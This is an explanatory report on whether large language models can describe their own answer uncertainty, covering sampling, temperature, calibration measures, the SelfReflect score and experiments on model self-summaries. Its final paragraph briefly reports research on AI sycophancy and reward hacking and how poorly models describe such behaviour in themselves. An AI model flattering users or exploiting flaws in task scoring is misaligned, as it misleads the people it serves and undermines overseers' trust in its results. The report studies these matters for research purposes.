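# Whether large language models can accurately report their own uncertainty

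## What it means for a language model to report its own uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. If a user asks it the same question twice, the answers may differ. Over fifty repeats, the model gives the same answer every time to some questions and several different answers to others. This variation is a measurable sign of how unsure the model is. Most people never see it because they ask only once, so they can learn of the model's uncertainty only from the text of that answer. This report is about whether models can accurately describe in text how much their own answers vary.

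The early work, from 2022, used models far weaker than today's. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own proposed answers were to be true, and did better when shown other answers they had given to the same question. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a confidence with each answer to arithmetic problems.

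### From a prompt to a spread of answers

The small pieces are tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

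Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give roughly 91%, 7% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they give 52%, 28% and 20%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. As it approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 100%, and the model produces the greedy answer, which is the text that comes from always taking the most probable next token.

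Greedy answers often differ from one run to the next, though in theory they should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together slightly changes the arithmetic for each of them. Users of some current models also can't choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say that setting one can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

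Sampling a model repeatedly on one question yields its answer distribution, which is the set of answers it would give and how often it would give each. This requires deciding which texts count as the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many responses at temperature 1 and have a second language model reduce each one to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. They use the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

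A model's measured uncertainty also depends on the temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked one model whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare, ten times at the usual temperature of 0.5 and ten times at a temperature they had tuned. The two settings gave different confidences in the same answers, and the usual settings were poorly calibrated across their tests. So a model's uncertainty has no single value unless we specify the temperature and the wording of the prompt.

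### One spread, four reports

A model's intrinsic confidence in an answer is how consistently it gives that answer under repeated sampling. In an invented example, a user asks what year the lighthouse at Carrow Point (also invented) opened, and ten samples at temperature 1 give 1887 seven times, 1878 twice and 1892 once. The intrinsic confidence in 1887 is then 0.7, though ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) used 20 extra answers per question, and *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) used 50.

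There are at least four ways to answer the user.

| Form | Text | What the reader cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | "It opened in 1887." | That other years came up at all |
| Percentage | "It opened in 1887 (70% confident)." | Which other years, and how many |
| Hedge | "It probably opened in 1887." | The other years, and the exact size of the doubt |
| Self-summary | "Most likely 1887 (about 70%), but it could be 1878 (20%) or 1892 (10%)." | Why the answers differ, and which one is right |

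The greedy answer would read the same if all ten samples had agreed. It also may not be the model's most common answer. For example, one answer might always start with the same token, which has a 40% probability, while another might start with any of three tokens at 20% each. Greedy decoding would pick the first answer, even though the second would appear in 60% of samples.

From a percentage, the reader learns how much doubt there is but not which other answers are possible. If a model gives a year with 70% confidence, the remaining 30% could be on one other year or spread across thirty, and the difference matters to someone about to check a parish record.

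Hedges are hard to interpret because words such as "probably" don't correspond to a fixed probability. Yona, Aharoni and Geva address this by scoring decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim based only on the response. They had a language model assign the scores, which generally agreed with a survey in which people attached probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely". Decisiveness and stated percentages are two ways to measure expressed confidence, which is how sure a response states or implies that the model is.

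Kirchhof and colleagues argue for the self-summary, and they built a distance, also named SelfReflect, to score how closely such a text matches the sampled answers. The self-summary carries the most information of the four forms, but it doesn't explain why the answers vary. The model may have learned the date poorly in training, or two lighthouses may share a name, in which case the question is ambiguous and more knowledge of either one won't help. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls reducible uncertainty epistemic and irreducible uncertainty aleatoric, and either kind could produce a count of 7, 2 and 1. The format also doesn't guarantee that the summary matches the samples. A model could just as fluently write "most likely 1887, but possibly 1901 or 1910", listing years that never appeared in any sample.

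### What "belief" means here

Papers in this field often use phrases such as what a model "believes" or "deems possible". Kirchhof and colleagues use them too, and explain in a footnote that they are shorthand for the answers a model could give if someone sampled it many times. In that sense, "the model believes at 70% that the lighthouse opened in 1887" means that about 70% of the sampled answers would give 1887. This statement makes no claim about a mind, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

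Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, read confidence the same way: "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that this makes honest reporting feasible in principle, because a model can report its own spread by matching its text to something its parameters already determine, without finding out whether 1887 is true. That seems right, but a network may be unable to state in a single answer a quantity that can be computed from its parameters, and only experiments can show whether it can.

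The shorthand is also weaker than some people want. Lin and colleagues defined an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally. Those representations could include information about uncertainty that no amount of sampling would reveal. They also pointed out that a model might look well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without holding the same "beliefs".

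### Three kinds of agreement

People who ask whether a model's confidence is "accurate" may mean any of three things, and a model can be accurate in one sense but not in another.

**Faithful calibration** is agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence. For a response with one claim, the score that Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed comes to

faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − intrinsic confidence|

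and for a longer response they average the gap over its claims. To get the intrinsic part they resample the question and subtract from 1 the share of new answers that contradict the claim. In the lighthouse case, a flat "It opened in 1887", with a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.7. "70% confident" scores 1. "I really don't know, maybe 1887", if readers take it as 0.3, scores 0.6, so the formula penalises too much hedging as well as too little. (To compare whole models, researchers average these scores evenly over levels of intrinsic confidence, in a measure known as cMFG.) *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to confidence that the model states as a number.

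That calculation does not use the true date. If the model gives 1887 in all ten samples but the lighthouse opened in 1878, "It certainly opened in 1887" is perfectly faithful but wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them.

**Factual calibration** is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are correct. Of all answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Calibration in this sense describes a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single one. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Developers seldom publish this figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public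 reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

**Discrimination** is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

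A model that attaches "60% confident" to every answer and gets 60% of its answers right has perfect factual calibration, but it has no discrimination (an AUROC of exactly 0.5) because the label never varies. The label can also be unfaithful to the model's intrinsic confidence. If the model repeats its answer every time on half of the questions (intrinsic confidence 1.0) and only one time in five on the other half (0.2), the constant 60% is off by 0.4 on every question, even though the average intrinsic confidence is also 0.6.

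A model can also rank its answers perfectly by confidence and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it answers ten questions, gets six right, and reports 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, since every correct answer outranks every error. But its average confidence is about 97% while its accuracy is 60%, and a reader who takes the numbers at face value will trust all ten answers.

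Real systems show weak discrimination, though how weak depends a lot on the set-up. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 self-evaluations by 13 models on four datasets. Average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the models were right than when they were wrong, and in 21 of the 52 model-dataset pairs it was higher when the model was wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports better discrimination for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, but only when the model rated its confidence after solving a problem. The AUROC was 0.791 for those ratings and 0.500 for ratings made beforehand.

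In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. To show what an AUROC in this range means in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Bringing the errors down to 5% by withholding the less confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. For example, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean what this section has called discrimination. To interpret a claim that a model is or isn't "calibrated", readers therefore need to know which quantity the researchers measured.

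### How training and reasoning come into it

If a model's intrinsic confidence matches its accuracy, a faithful report of that confidence will also be factually calibrated. Whether intrinsic confidence matches accuracy depends on how developers trained the model and on how it arrives at an answer.

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model that predicts the next token of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

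Chain-of-thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before its final answer, often because it has been prompted to. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to do this by default. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning workloads, is a current example.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models and their further-trained versions, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. Each model answered in a single word, in a full sentence or with a chain-of-thought. Intrinsic confidence reliably matched accuracy only when base models answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers attribute this match to pretraining. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It would predict text better if it shifted some probability to other answers, so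 pretraining should remove the mismatch, provided that the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. With a chain-of-thought it often can't, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't yet written. The explanation also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than predicting text.

Some of the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration may be easy to repair. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked miscalibrated after training on human feedback, but that adjusting the temperature fixed much of this on several multiple-choice tests.

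## Measuring whether a summary matches the model's answers

A self-summary is a single text, while an answer distribution is many texts with a frequency for each, so there is no obvious way to compare them. A researcher could check a summary like "1887 (70%), 1878 (20%), 1892 (10%)" against the counts, but many summaries put likelihoods into words, and many answers contain more than a date. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a model that usually names Paris as the main city of France, sometimes names Marseille or Toulouse, and sometimes adds that Paris hosts the government. The summary "The capital of France is Paris" leaves out Marseille and Toulouse. A summary that adds that Orléans was once the capital makes a claim that appears in none of the samples. A summary could also list the right cities but rank them wrongly.

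The easiest way to measure the match is to show another language model the summary and the samples and ask it for a rating, as some earlier researchers did. Kirchhof and colleagues found that such ratings miss small differences, so they based their score on the cloze test, an exercise from the 1950s in which language learners fill in words missing from a passage. Suppose one person has read the summary and another has read all the samples, and both see a fresh answer from the model with one word blanked out. If they would always make the same guesses, the summary is as informative as the samples.

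### From an ideal summary to missing words

Let A stand for the sampled answers, S for a summary of them, and B for one further answer from the same model to the same question. Kirchhof and colleagues define an ideal summary as one for which

I(A; B) = I(S; B)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The samples help predict B because they show what the model tends to answer. A summary written only from the samples can't help more than the samples do, so the equation requires the summary to keep everything in them that helps predict B.

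The same condition can take the form of a prediction:

p(B | A) = p(B | S)

Someone who has read only the summary S should give each possible next answer B the same probability as someone who has read all the samples A. Statisticians call such a summary predictively sufficient. Because S depends only on A, the mutual information between A and B exceeds that between S and B by whatever A can still add about B for someone who already has S. This difference is zero exactly when the two readers' predictions agree, so S is predictively sufficient exactly when the two mutual informations are equal.

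There are far too many possible answers to compare their probabilities one by one, so the last step goes down to single words. If Bᵢ is the word at position i and B₋ᵢ is the rest of the answer, the condition becomes

p(Bᵢ | A, B₋ᵢ) = p(Bᵢ | S, B₋ᵢ) for every position i

If the predictions agree on whole answers, they clearly agree on single words too. The reverse is less obvious. Take two answers of the same length and turn one into the other by changing one word at a time. At each change, the fill-in probabilities determine how much more likely the text is before the change than after it. If the summary and the samples lead to the same fill-in probabilities everywhere, they also lead to the same ratio between the probabilities of any two answers. Since the probabilities add up to 1 in both cases, they must be identical. (The proof assumes that no text has a probability of exactly zero, which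 is true of a language model that uses the softmax.)

The derivation leaves two gaps. First, a summary written in a private code would still satisfy the mutual information equation. If the writer always swapped "Paris" and "Toulouse", the text would lose no information, but it would mislead anyone who didn't know the code. Only using a judge model that takes words in their ordinary sense rules this out. Second, the derivation shows that a perfect summary gets a distance of zero, but not which of two imperfect summaries should get the lower distance. Only experiments can show whether the score ranks imperfect summaries sensibly.

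### How the score works

For each question, the procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers sample 50 reference answers from the model, and then 50 further answers at temperature 1.
2. They blank out one word of a further answer. They do this for every word in turn, except very common ones such as "the".
3. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, fills the gap twice. One prompt contains the question and the summary, and the other contains the question and the 50 reference answers. Each prompt yields a probability for every token in the judge's vocabulary.
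4. They flatten both sets of probabilities with a temperature of 5, written τ = 5.
5. They compute the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets, and average it over all the gaps.

The SelfReflect score of a summarising method is the average over 1,000 questions per dataset.

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. That depends on what counts as far. One could place "Barton" closer to "Deakin" than to "Tuesday", but Kirchhof and colleagues treat any two different tokens as equally far apart. The distance then reduces to half the sum of the absolute differences:

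distance = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The paper's example question is who was the first prime minister of Australia. The summary gives Edmund Barton a 70% chance and lists Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as other possibilities. The test sentence is "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."

| Word in the gap | Judge given the summary | Judge given the samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
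| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| All other tokens (the remainder) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Half the sum of the differences is 0.10, so the summary puts a tenth of the probability in the wrong place. The figure could be as high as 0.11, depending on how the remainder is spread. The summary gives "Deakin" a somewhat higher probability than the samples do. Deakin's first name was actually Alfred, but this doesn't affect the score, which compares the summary only with the model's answers.

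Flattening changes the numbers a lot. If the figures above are the judge's predictions before flattening, applying τ = 5 to the three named words alone would shrink the distance from about 0.10 to about 0.02. Kirchhof and colleagues flatten the predictions because a judge trained to follow instructions otherwise puts nearly all of its probability on one word and almost none on synonyms. They found that τ = 5 helped the score separate good summaries from slightly worse ones.

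A second example uses seven sampled answers to the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four samples name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. A summary that names only Röntgen scores 0.102. Adding the others as less likely options improves the score to 0.084, and mentioning Röntgen's discovery of X-rays improves it to 0.078. A summary that lists everyone but calls Becquerel the most likely winner scores 0.092, which is rightly worse than the version with the right order but still better than naming Röntgen alone. Scoring the misordered list above Röntgen alone makes sense for a reader who wants to know which names the model might give, but it is backwards for one who will act on the first name in the list.

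### Three tests of the score

Kirchhof and colleagues first tested the score on pairs of summaries where they knew in advance which was better. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered 3,000 open-ended questions 50 times each, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote good summaries of the answers, bad versions with altered facts, and almost-good versions that were true to the answers but left out some possibilities or details. Other pairs tested particular faults, such as joining the options with "or" without indicating which was more likely. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each measure gave the better summary the better score. The LM judge is a language model that rates from 0 to 10 how well a summary matches the answers, and the embedding measure compares numerical representations of the texts.

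| Better summary against worse one | SelfReflect | LM judge | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good against bad | 98.8% | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| Good against almost-good | 93.2% | 47.3% | 65.5% |
| Likelihood in words against majority answer only | 85.3% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| Likelihood in words against plain "or" list | 72.8% | 34.6% | 44.0% |
| Percentages against plain "or" list | 80.1% | 35.1% | 36.7% |

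Nearly any measure can detect altered facts. The measures differ when the worse summary is accurate but incomplete, where the LM judge does no better than chance. Ties may explain part of this, since the judge's scale from 0 to 10 is coarse. The results were similar when people wrote the summaries for another 334 questions. SelfReflect scored the good summary higher than the almost-good one in 94.6% of pairs, compared with 54.2% for the LM judge.

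The researchers also tried a version that scored whole answers without blanking out single words. According to the theory, a perfect summary should satisfy both versions. But when comparing good summaries with almost-good ones, the whole-answer version was right in only 33.6% of pairs, so the choice of version matters a great deal when summaries are imperfect.

The second test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. A model's answers to each question form a distribution over four letters, so the researchers could calculate exactly how far a summary's percentages were from the real ones. They wrote summaries of varying quality, including overconfident ones and ones with random percentages, and checked whether each measure ranked them in the same order as the exact calculation. On single questions, the LM judge did better, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.65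 for SelfReflect. Averaged over the whole dataset, both reached 1.00, but that only required ranking a few kinds of summary correctly. A plain rating may therefore be the better tool for a single question with explicit percentages.

In the third test, people saw a question, ten answers from the model Phi-4 and two summaries, and chose the summary that fitted the answers better. Five people judged each pair, over 200 questions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. SelfReflect's choices agreed with the majority choice at α = 0.690, and the LM judge's at 0.517. Individual raters agreed with each other at 0.723. SelfReflect scored almost as high as the human raters, but the comparison slightly favors it because the majority choice of five people is more stable than one person's choice.

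Agreement also varied with the kind of pair. It was 0.990 for good against bad summaries, where the choice was obvious, but only 0.329 for greedy answers against summaries written after a chain-of-thought. The raters' own agreement on the latter pairs was only 0.452, so the right choice was often unclear. This matters because the finding that models can't summarise their own answer distributions rests partly on such comparisons.

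### Limits of the score

SelfReflect scores can be interpreted only against baselines, as Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge. In the main results, the averages for every model and method lie between 0.084 and 0.129, and differences of a few thousandths determine which method ranks first. Summaries written by people who had read samples from Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.090, so zero is out of reach in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues considered a simpler measure that runs from 0 to 1, the share of gaps where the judge's top word is the same whether it sees the summary or the samples. However, this measure was less sensitive to the difference between good and almost-good summaries.

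Detecting small differences also takes a lot of computation. With 50 reference answers and 50 test answers, averages stabilize at around 1,000 questions, which takes 67 minutes on eight A100 processors. For quick development work, the researchers recommend 10 of each and 500 questions, which takes nine minutes. The score doesn't work with only one reference answer, because the best "summary" of a single answer is a copy of it, and greedy answers then score higher than summaries based on many samples.

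The score does not penalise length either. Pasting all 50 samples together would probably score extremely well but be useless to a reader, so the researchers recommend reporting the length of summaries alongside their scores. Longer summaries seem to bring little benefit. When the researchers raised the number of samples behind each summary from 10 to 100, the average length grew from 93 to 138 characters, but the score only improved from 0.084 to 0.082.

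The score also depends on how much detail a summary includes, not only on how well it describes the uncertainty. In the Nobel example, a summary lost points for leaving out the X-rays, though they have nothing to do with who else might have won. A short summary that gets every option and likelihood right can therefore score worse than a fuller one that describes the uncertainty no better. It is also unclear how to treat questions where the model gives a different answer nearly every time. The most useful reply may be "Some large British technology firm, but I'm not sure which", and Kirchhof and colleagues leave open whether a good summary should look like that or like a long list.

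Finally, both sides of the comparison depend on the judge, because the reference side is the judge's prediction after it has processed 50 answers, not a count of those answers. Kirchhof and colleagues tried four judges and call the score very robust to the choice. Their results support this for coarse differences: every judge separated good from bad summaries in over 98% of pairs and good from almost-good in at least 93%. But when the summaries differed only in whether they indicated which options were likelier, results ranged from 48% to 88%, depending on the judge and on the model that produced the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge they chose, stayed above 70%. The score is therefore more reliable for measuring which answers a summary covers than for measuring how well it conveys their likelihoods.

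### Whether variation under sampling is belief

SelfReflect treats answers sampled at one temperature and with one wording as the truth about a model's uncertainty. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that this requires an assumption researchers usually leave unstated, which they call "sampling faithfulness". The assumption is that how often a model generates an answer equals its credence, the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Nothing guarantees this, since uncertainty in a model's credence comes from not knowing the facts, while variation in its generated answers comes from drawing tokens at random.

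Researchers can't observe a credence directly, but they can check whether sampled frequencies obey the laws of probability, as coherent credences do. Suppose one question asks where the designer of the Carrow Point lighthouse was born, and a second gives the designer's name and asks only for the birthplace. Anyone who can answer the first question correctly can also answer the second, so confidence should be at least as high on the second. Matta and colleagues sampled a Qwen reasoning model 16 times on each of many such pairs and found lower confidence on the second question in 31% of them. In a separate test, rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted sampled confidence by 0.163 on average.

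Part of this must be noise. With 16 samples, a confidence near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125, so two runs of the same question would differ by about 0.14 on average. (The noise is smaller when confidence is near 0 or 1.) Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the explanation, because sensitivity to wording grew when they went from 4 samples to 16 across six models, while noise should have shrunk. If they are right, either the model has coherent beliefs that sampling misrepresents, or it has no coherent beliefs. The second seems at least as plausible, and it would mean there are no hidden beliefs for a summary to match instead of the sampled answers.

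Sensitivity to wording creates a problem for SelfReflect. The 50 samples are answers to the plain question, but the self-summary prompt adds instructions to cover the main possible answers and indicate which are likelier, a much bigger change than a paraphrase. A model might correctly describe how its answers would vary under the longer prompt and still score badly against samples from the shorter one. Similarly, if all 50 samples give 1887 as the year the lighthouse opened and the summary adds "possibly 1901", 1901 counts as an error, even if the model would have given that answer to a slightly reworded question.

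*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes sampling answers to a question and to paraphrases of it, then measuring how far the distribution of answers shifts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) warns that a model can be less reliable than its consistent answers to a repeated question suggest.

Temperature is also a choice. A value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it isn't always the most informative setting. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), sampled uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones best at 0.5. The paper's explanation is that higher temperatures make answers more varied but less accurate. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) cautions that low temperatures understate uncertainty, while high ones add noise unrelated to it. With Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) counted more false answers as certain at 0.5 than at 1.

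Post-training also changes the spread of a model's sampled answers. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version further trained on human feedback. The AUROC of sampled confidence fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. The drop probably doesn't reflect a change in what the model knew, because such training mainly teaches a model which responses people prefer.

The samples can also miss information that the network contains. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in the samples. One question was which company makes the Volvo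 B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. A perfect summary of the samples would have given BMW as the almost certain answer. But the probe was trained on answers labelled for correctness, so its ranking shows that the model contained useful information, not that it believed the answer was Volvo Buses.

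Sampling is still hard to replace. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with stated confidence and internal probes, which often disagree, and found that agreement among samples was the most informative single signal. Sampling took about ten times as much computation as asking the model for its confidence.

Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate some of these concerns. They write that they deliberately designed SelfReflect to measure faithfulness to a model's subjective uncertainty rather than truth. This answers the objection that a consistent model can be wrong. It also means that SelfReflect doesn't need to assume that consistent answers are more likely to be correct, an assumption that *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) finds behind many sampling methods.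 But their reply doesn't answer Matta and colleagues, who question whether sampling captures subjective uncertainty in the first place.

The better defence is that Kirchhof and colleagues use the language of belief only as shorthand for the sampled answers. A low score then shows that a summary closely matches what the model would answer to that question, in that wording and at that temperature. To conclude from a high score that the model was hiding or misreporting a belief, one would also have to show that the sampled answers express what it believes.

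## Asking models to summarise the answers they would give

Kirchhof and colleagues used their score to test whether 20 models could write accurate self-summaries. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they range from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary instruction-tuned models and four are reasoning models. The researchers gave each model 1,000 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, which people typed into Google; TriviaQA, which comes from quizzes; and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models.

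The researchers compared four methods. The baseline is the greedy answer. A direct prompt asks the model to summarise the main possible answers, using phrases such as "most likely" and "could also be", and to give a plain answer if only one is possible. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason about the possibilities before giving the same kind of summary. Sample and summarise is the only method that shows the model its own answers. The model answers the question 10 or 20 times independently, then receives those answers in a new prompt and summarises them.

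### Prompting and reasoning

The table gives the scores of seven models, averaged over the three collections and multiplied by 1,000. Lower scores are better. The last two are reasoning models, which reasoned before writing their summaries.

| Model | Questions where the answer never varied | Greedy answer | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought or reasoning | Sample and summarise (20 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
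| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | – | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B | – | 93 | – | 96 | 85 |

The direct prompt did worse than the greedy answer for 11 of the 16 instruction-tuned models and scored within about a point of it for the other five. Adding a chain-of-thought usually made the summaries even worse. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no method without sampling beats the greedy answer. Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Ministral 8B are small exceptions, as each improved by about two points with a chain-of-thought. The smallest model's gain may just reflect length, which the score doesn't penalise. Its chain-of-thought summaries averaged 897 characters, compared with 130 for its greedy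 answers.

The greedy answer is hard to beat, though. If a model gives the same answer all 50 times, that answer is already a good summary, and any alternative the model adds is an error. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions. A method that always hedges will do worse than the greedy answer on those questions, even if it does well on the rest.

The SimpleQA results show how much uniform answers matter, because answers vary most there. Five models gave a uniform answer to at most 5% of the questions, and their chain-of-thought summaries all did better than the greedy answer, by one to five points. For the other 11 models, which gave uniform answers to at least 15% of the questions, the greedy answer did better. So prompting can help a little when a model is unsure about nearly everything. But uniform answers can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 72B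 gave them to only 18% of the questions and its chain-of-thought summaries still did worse than the greedy answer, 95 to 100.

Reasoning models did no better, but two of the four results are weaker evidence because the models were describing another model's answers. Kirchhof and colleagues wanted reference answers written without reasoning, but found no way to switch reasoning off in QwQ 32B or DeepSeek's R1 Distill 32B, so they sampled the answers from Qwen2.5 32B, a closely related model. QwQ scored 105, the same as Qwen2.5 32B scored when it described its own answers after a chain-of-thought. If models had useful inside knowledge of how their own answers vary, Qwen2.5 32B should have had an advantage here, though QwQ's stronger reasoning may have offset it.

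The two Qwen3 models did summarise their own answers, and their summaries scored only three points (32B) and one point (8B) below the greedy answer. But even these models reasoned before writing the summaries and not before giving the reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model can predict the answers it would give after reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task closer to that question, in which a model must predict the probabilities it will assign to two actions in an ethical dilemma once it has reasoned step by step.

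### What the summaries get wrong

To see why prompting failed, Kirchhof and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 72B's chain-of-thought summaries more closely. For 500 questions from each collection, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the sampled answers agreed and, separately, whether the summary named one answer or several.

| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers agree | 18% | 36% |
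| Sampled answers differ | 7% | 39% |

Kirchhof and colleagues say that whether a summary expresses uncertainty is nearly independent of how much the sampled answers vary, but the figures show a weak correlation of about 0.21. Summaries named several options 85% of the time when the sampled answers differed (39 out of 46) and 67% of the time even when they agreed (36 out of 54).

Part of that link comes from mixing easy and hard questions. The two rates were about 58% and 81% on TriviaQA, 71% and 80% on Natural Questions, and 91% and 88% on SimpleQA. The model hedged more on the harder collections, where its answers also varied more, so pooling the three creates some correlation by itself. There is no correlation within SimpleQA. A model that could recognise hard-looking questions but had no information about its own answers might produce a similar pattern.

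The table may also overstate the needless hedging a little. Gemini was instructed to count a set of answers as agreeing even if one or two differed, but to count a summary as uncertain if it mentioned even one alternative. A summary that correctly reported a rare answer would therefore be counted as a mismatch.

A summary can list several options without listing the ones the model gives when sampled, so the 39% is not a success rate either. Asked when the municipality of Valdivia in Colombia was founded, the model gave ten different dates in ten samples, ranging from 1616 to 1886. Its summary offered two dates in 1679, a year that appeared in none of the samples. Asked about the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, it gave 1988 in all ten samples, but its summary also listed 1986 as possible. Asked which A-road passes through both Preston and Harrogate, it gave the A65 in seven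 samples and the A59 in three, but in its summary it answered that no single road does.

### Summarising sampled answers

With 20 samples, sample and summarise beat the greedy answer for 19 of the 20 models, by 4 to 14 points. The exception was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is probably too weak to summarise a list of 20 answers.

The method works because the model only has to read a list of its answers and report which ones appear and how often, rather than work out how its answers would vary. People did this about as well. On a separate set of questions, human summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90, and the model's own scored 88. So these models can describe a spread of answers in words once they see it, but the results give no evidence that they have any other information about it.

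*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Models' general descriptions of themselves barely correlated with their measured behaviour, at 0.04 on average. The correlation rose to 0.19 when models saw records of their own past behaviour, but an outside analyst with the same records reached 0.28. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.53.

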